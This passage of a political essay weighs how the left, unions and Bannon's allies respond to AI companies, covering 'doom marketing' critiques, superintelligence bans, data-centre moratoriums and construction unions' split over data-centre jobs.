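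Merchant doubts that AI will kill everyone but thinks the fear of it may help the movement against the AI companies. He has long accused the industry of "doom marketing", using talk of catastrophe to impress investors, customers and governments. He worries instead about how people use AI, including for mass surveillance, replacing workers and producing lists of people for governments to kill. He says Coxon's warning spread further than earlier ones because the companies had become much richer and the public had seen how their executives behaved, learned what data centres cost, and spent the year reading about AI models going rogue.

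Phillips and Merchant both want the public to restrain AI companies and could easily support many of the same laws, but they would prioritize them differently. If Merchant is right, a treaty against superintelligence uses up political effort on a disaster that will not happen, while surveillance and job losses continue. But leaving out the largest dangers could be a terrible mistake if Phillips is right.

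Merchant's hope also carries a risk that Phillips's fable illustrates. Supporters who join because they expect a catastrophe may leave if it doesn't happen, and may not believe the next warning.

Whether such warnings are good for business depends on what comes with them. A company that warns of catastrophe and keeps building may attract investors, but AI-related shares fell when the companies called for a slower pace in September. A single day's trading is weak evidence, though it makes sense that investors would prefer a powerful technology to a delayed one. Along with his warnings, Sanders calls for a ban and a pause, which the companies' investors have good reason to fear.

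Other writers complain that talk of doom distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic adds that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and makes people unfamiliar with the technology more likely to accept its mistakes.

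This danger applies to Sanders too, since someone who hears him describe AI as almost unstoppable might trust a chatbot's medical advice too much. But he has also addressed present harms. His assembly speech covered jobs, children and deepfakes, and he proposed a halt to data centres months before he proposed a ban on superintelligence.

Some on the left think the dispute over extinction doesn't have to be settled first. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have so much power over the future, whether or not they cause our extinction. Garrison Lovely takes the largest risks more seriously in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), but he too concludes that managing them means confronting the industry's concentrated power. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) concludes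 from recent reports of AI's destructive power that we should be afraid and "regulate aggressively".

### The technology elite and the unions

Kishore criticises Sanders for sharing a stage with Trump's allies, and Miles Kampf-Lassin gives another reason to distrust them. His essay for In These Times, published on the day of the assembly, describes the technology elite and Trump's government as partners. It opens with a June 2024 fundraiser that brought in $12 million for Trump at the San Francisco mansion of the investor David Sacks. JD Vance, who arranged it, became vice president, and Sacks became the administration's "AI and crypto czar".

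Kampf-Lassin draws on *End Times Fascism*, by Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, to explain what these men want. The book describes a movement that expects civilisation to collapse and plans for a chosen few to survive, instead of changing the systems that cause the crisis. If this is right, Bannon's plan looks hopeless, because he is asking Trump to restrain the people who helped put him in power. But the partnership may be looser than Kampf-Lassin suggests, since parts of Trump's movement, including Bannon, have turned against the industry.

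In August, Kampf-Lassin described the fight against data centres as part of a wider effort to make AI serve the public. In These Times' *It's Time to Topple the AI Oligarchy* condemns the data company Palantir for helping the government track down immigrants. Bannon's followers also say they fear surveillance, but many of them want more deportations. The two camps could agree to oppose "surveillance" and later disagree about its most prominent use, which is finding immigrants to deport.

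If the left does not want Bannon's help, it has to build enough power without him. Common Dreams' *Wanted* (28 September 2026) called for an organised political movement to counter the "AI oligarchs". It cited the great movements Americans had built against corporate interests as grounds for hope. A new movement would need members, money and experienced organisers. Unions have all three, and because many of their members vote Republican, they could reach conservative workers without going through Bannon. But unions disagree about data centres.

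In a resolution approved at the AFL-CIO's convention in June, delegates acknowledged AI's threats to workers but said "responsible data center growth" was possible with union labour. Some building unions are much keener on data centres. Don Slaiman, of an electricians' local in the Washington area, called them the "aqueducts of our era" and praised the union jobs they create.

Stephen Lerner, who worked on the Justice for Janitors campaign, thinks these unions are making a serious mistake. In *It's Time for Labor to Join the Fight Against Data Centers*, published by In These Times, he reports that union membership among American construction workers has fallen from about 80 per cent at the end of the Second World War to 11 per cent now, even though the industry has gained almost 7 million jobs over that period. In his view, the building unions lack unionised jobs rather than construction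 jobs, so a boom will not necessarily help them.

A boom could even weaken the building unions. They increasingly rely on project labour agreements, which set pay and conditions for a single large project. Their members move to these well-paid projects, and non-union firms take over the smaller jobs they leave behind. When the large projects end, the unions have lost much of their ordinary work. Lerner says this happened when union members built Washington's Metro in the 1970s and 1980s. Erlich (2026), in *Construction's Data Center Gamble*, likewise urges the building unions to keep organising instead of treating the boom as a solution.

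The mechanism is plausible, but construction unions were weakening across the country in those decades, so the Metro can't have been the main cause. The argument is also little help to an electrician with a mortgage to pay, because a moratorium would take away her work next year in return for a stronger union that may come later or not at all.

Lerner also argues that unions grow when they join larger movements, as they did in the 1930s. He counts more than 340 protests against data centres in 42 states since January 2025, and some 220 new local groups in three months of 2026. But the unions of the 1930s also benefited from a new federal law that protected the right to organise. People who oppose a data centre today will not necessarily join a union, and those who do are more likely to be teachers or nurses than electricians. The building unions would bear most of the losses, while most of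 the new members would join other unions.

Staying out is also risky, because the right is already organising and a worker angry about a data centre may join whichever group turns up first. Kishore reports that Kremer's group, Humans First, was running a 35-stop "Data Center Revolt" bus tour. Workers Vanguard's *Labor Must Lead Fight Against AI Bosses* (2026), from another Trotskyist group, calls for unions to lead the fight themselves. It explains that many people feel they have no control over AI and see blocking a data centre as one of the few things they can do about it.

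Ginny Hogan suggests a compromise in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), in which the building unions could make demands of the AI companies about safety, job protection and profit sharing. The unions have some leverage, because developers need local allies more as the public turns against them. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 per cent in March to 61 per cent in July in Annenberg Public Policy Center polls cited by Jacobin. But the demands would have little effect unless the unions were willing to turn down work from companies that refused to meet their demands.

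In Jacobin, Phillips asks the left not to demonise construction workers as "class traitors" for taking jobs building data centres. Sanders has a practical reason to take that advice, because the data centre moratorium is both the demand on which he and Bannon agree most closely and the one most likely to turn the building unions against him. He could try to win them back by tying the moratorium to public spending on other construction, such as housing and power lines, which would employ many of the same people.
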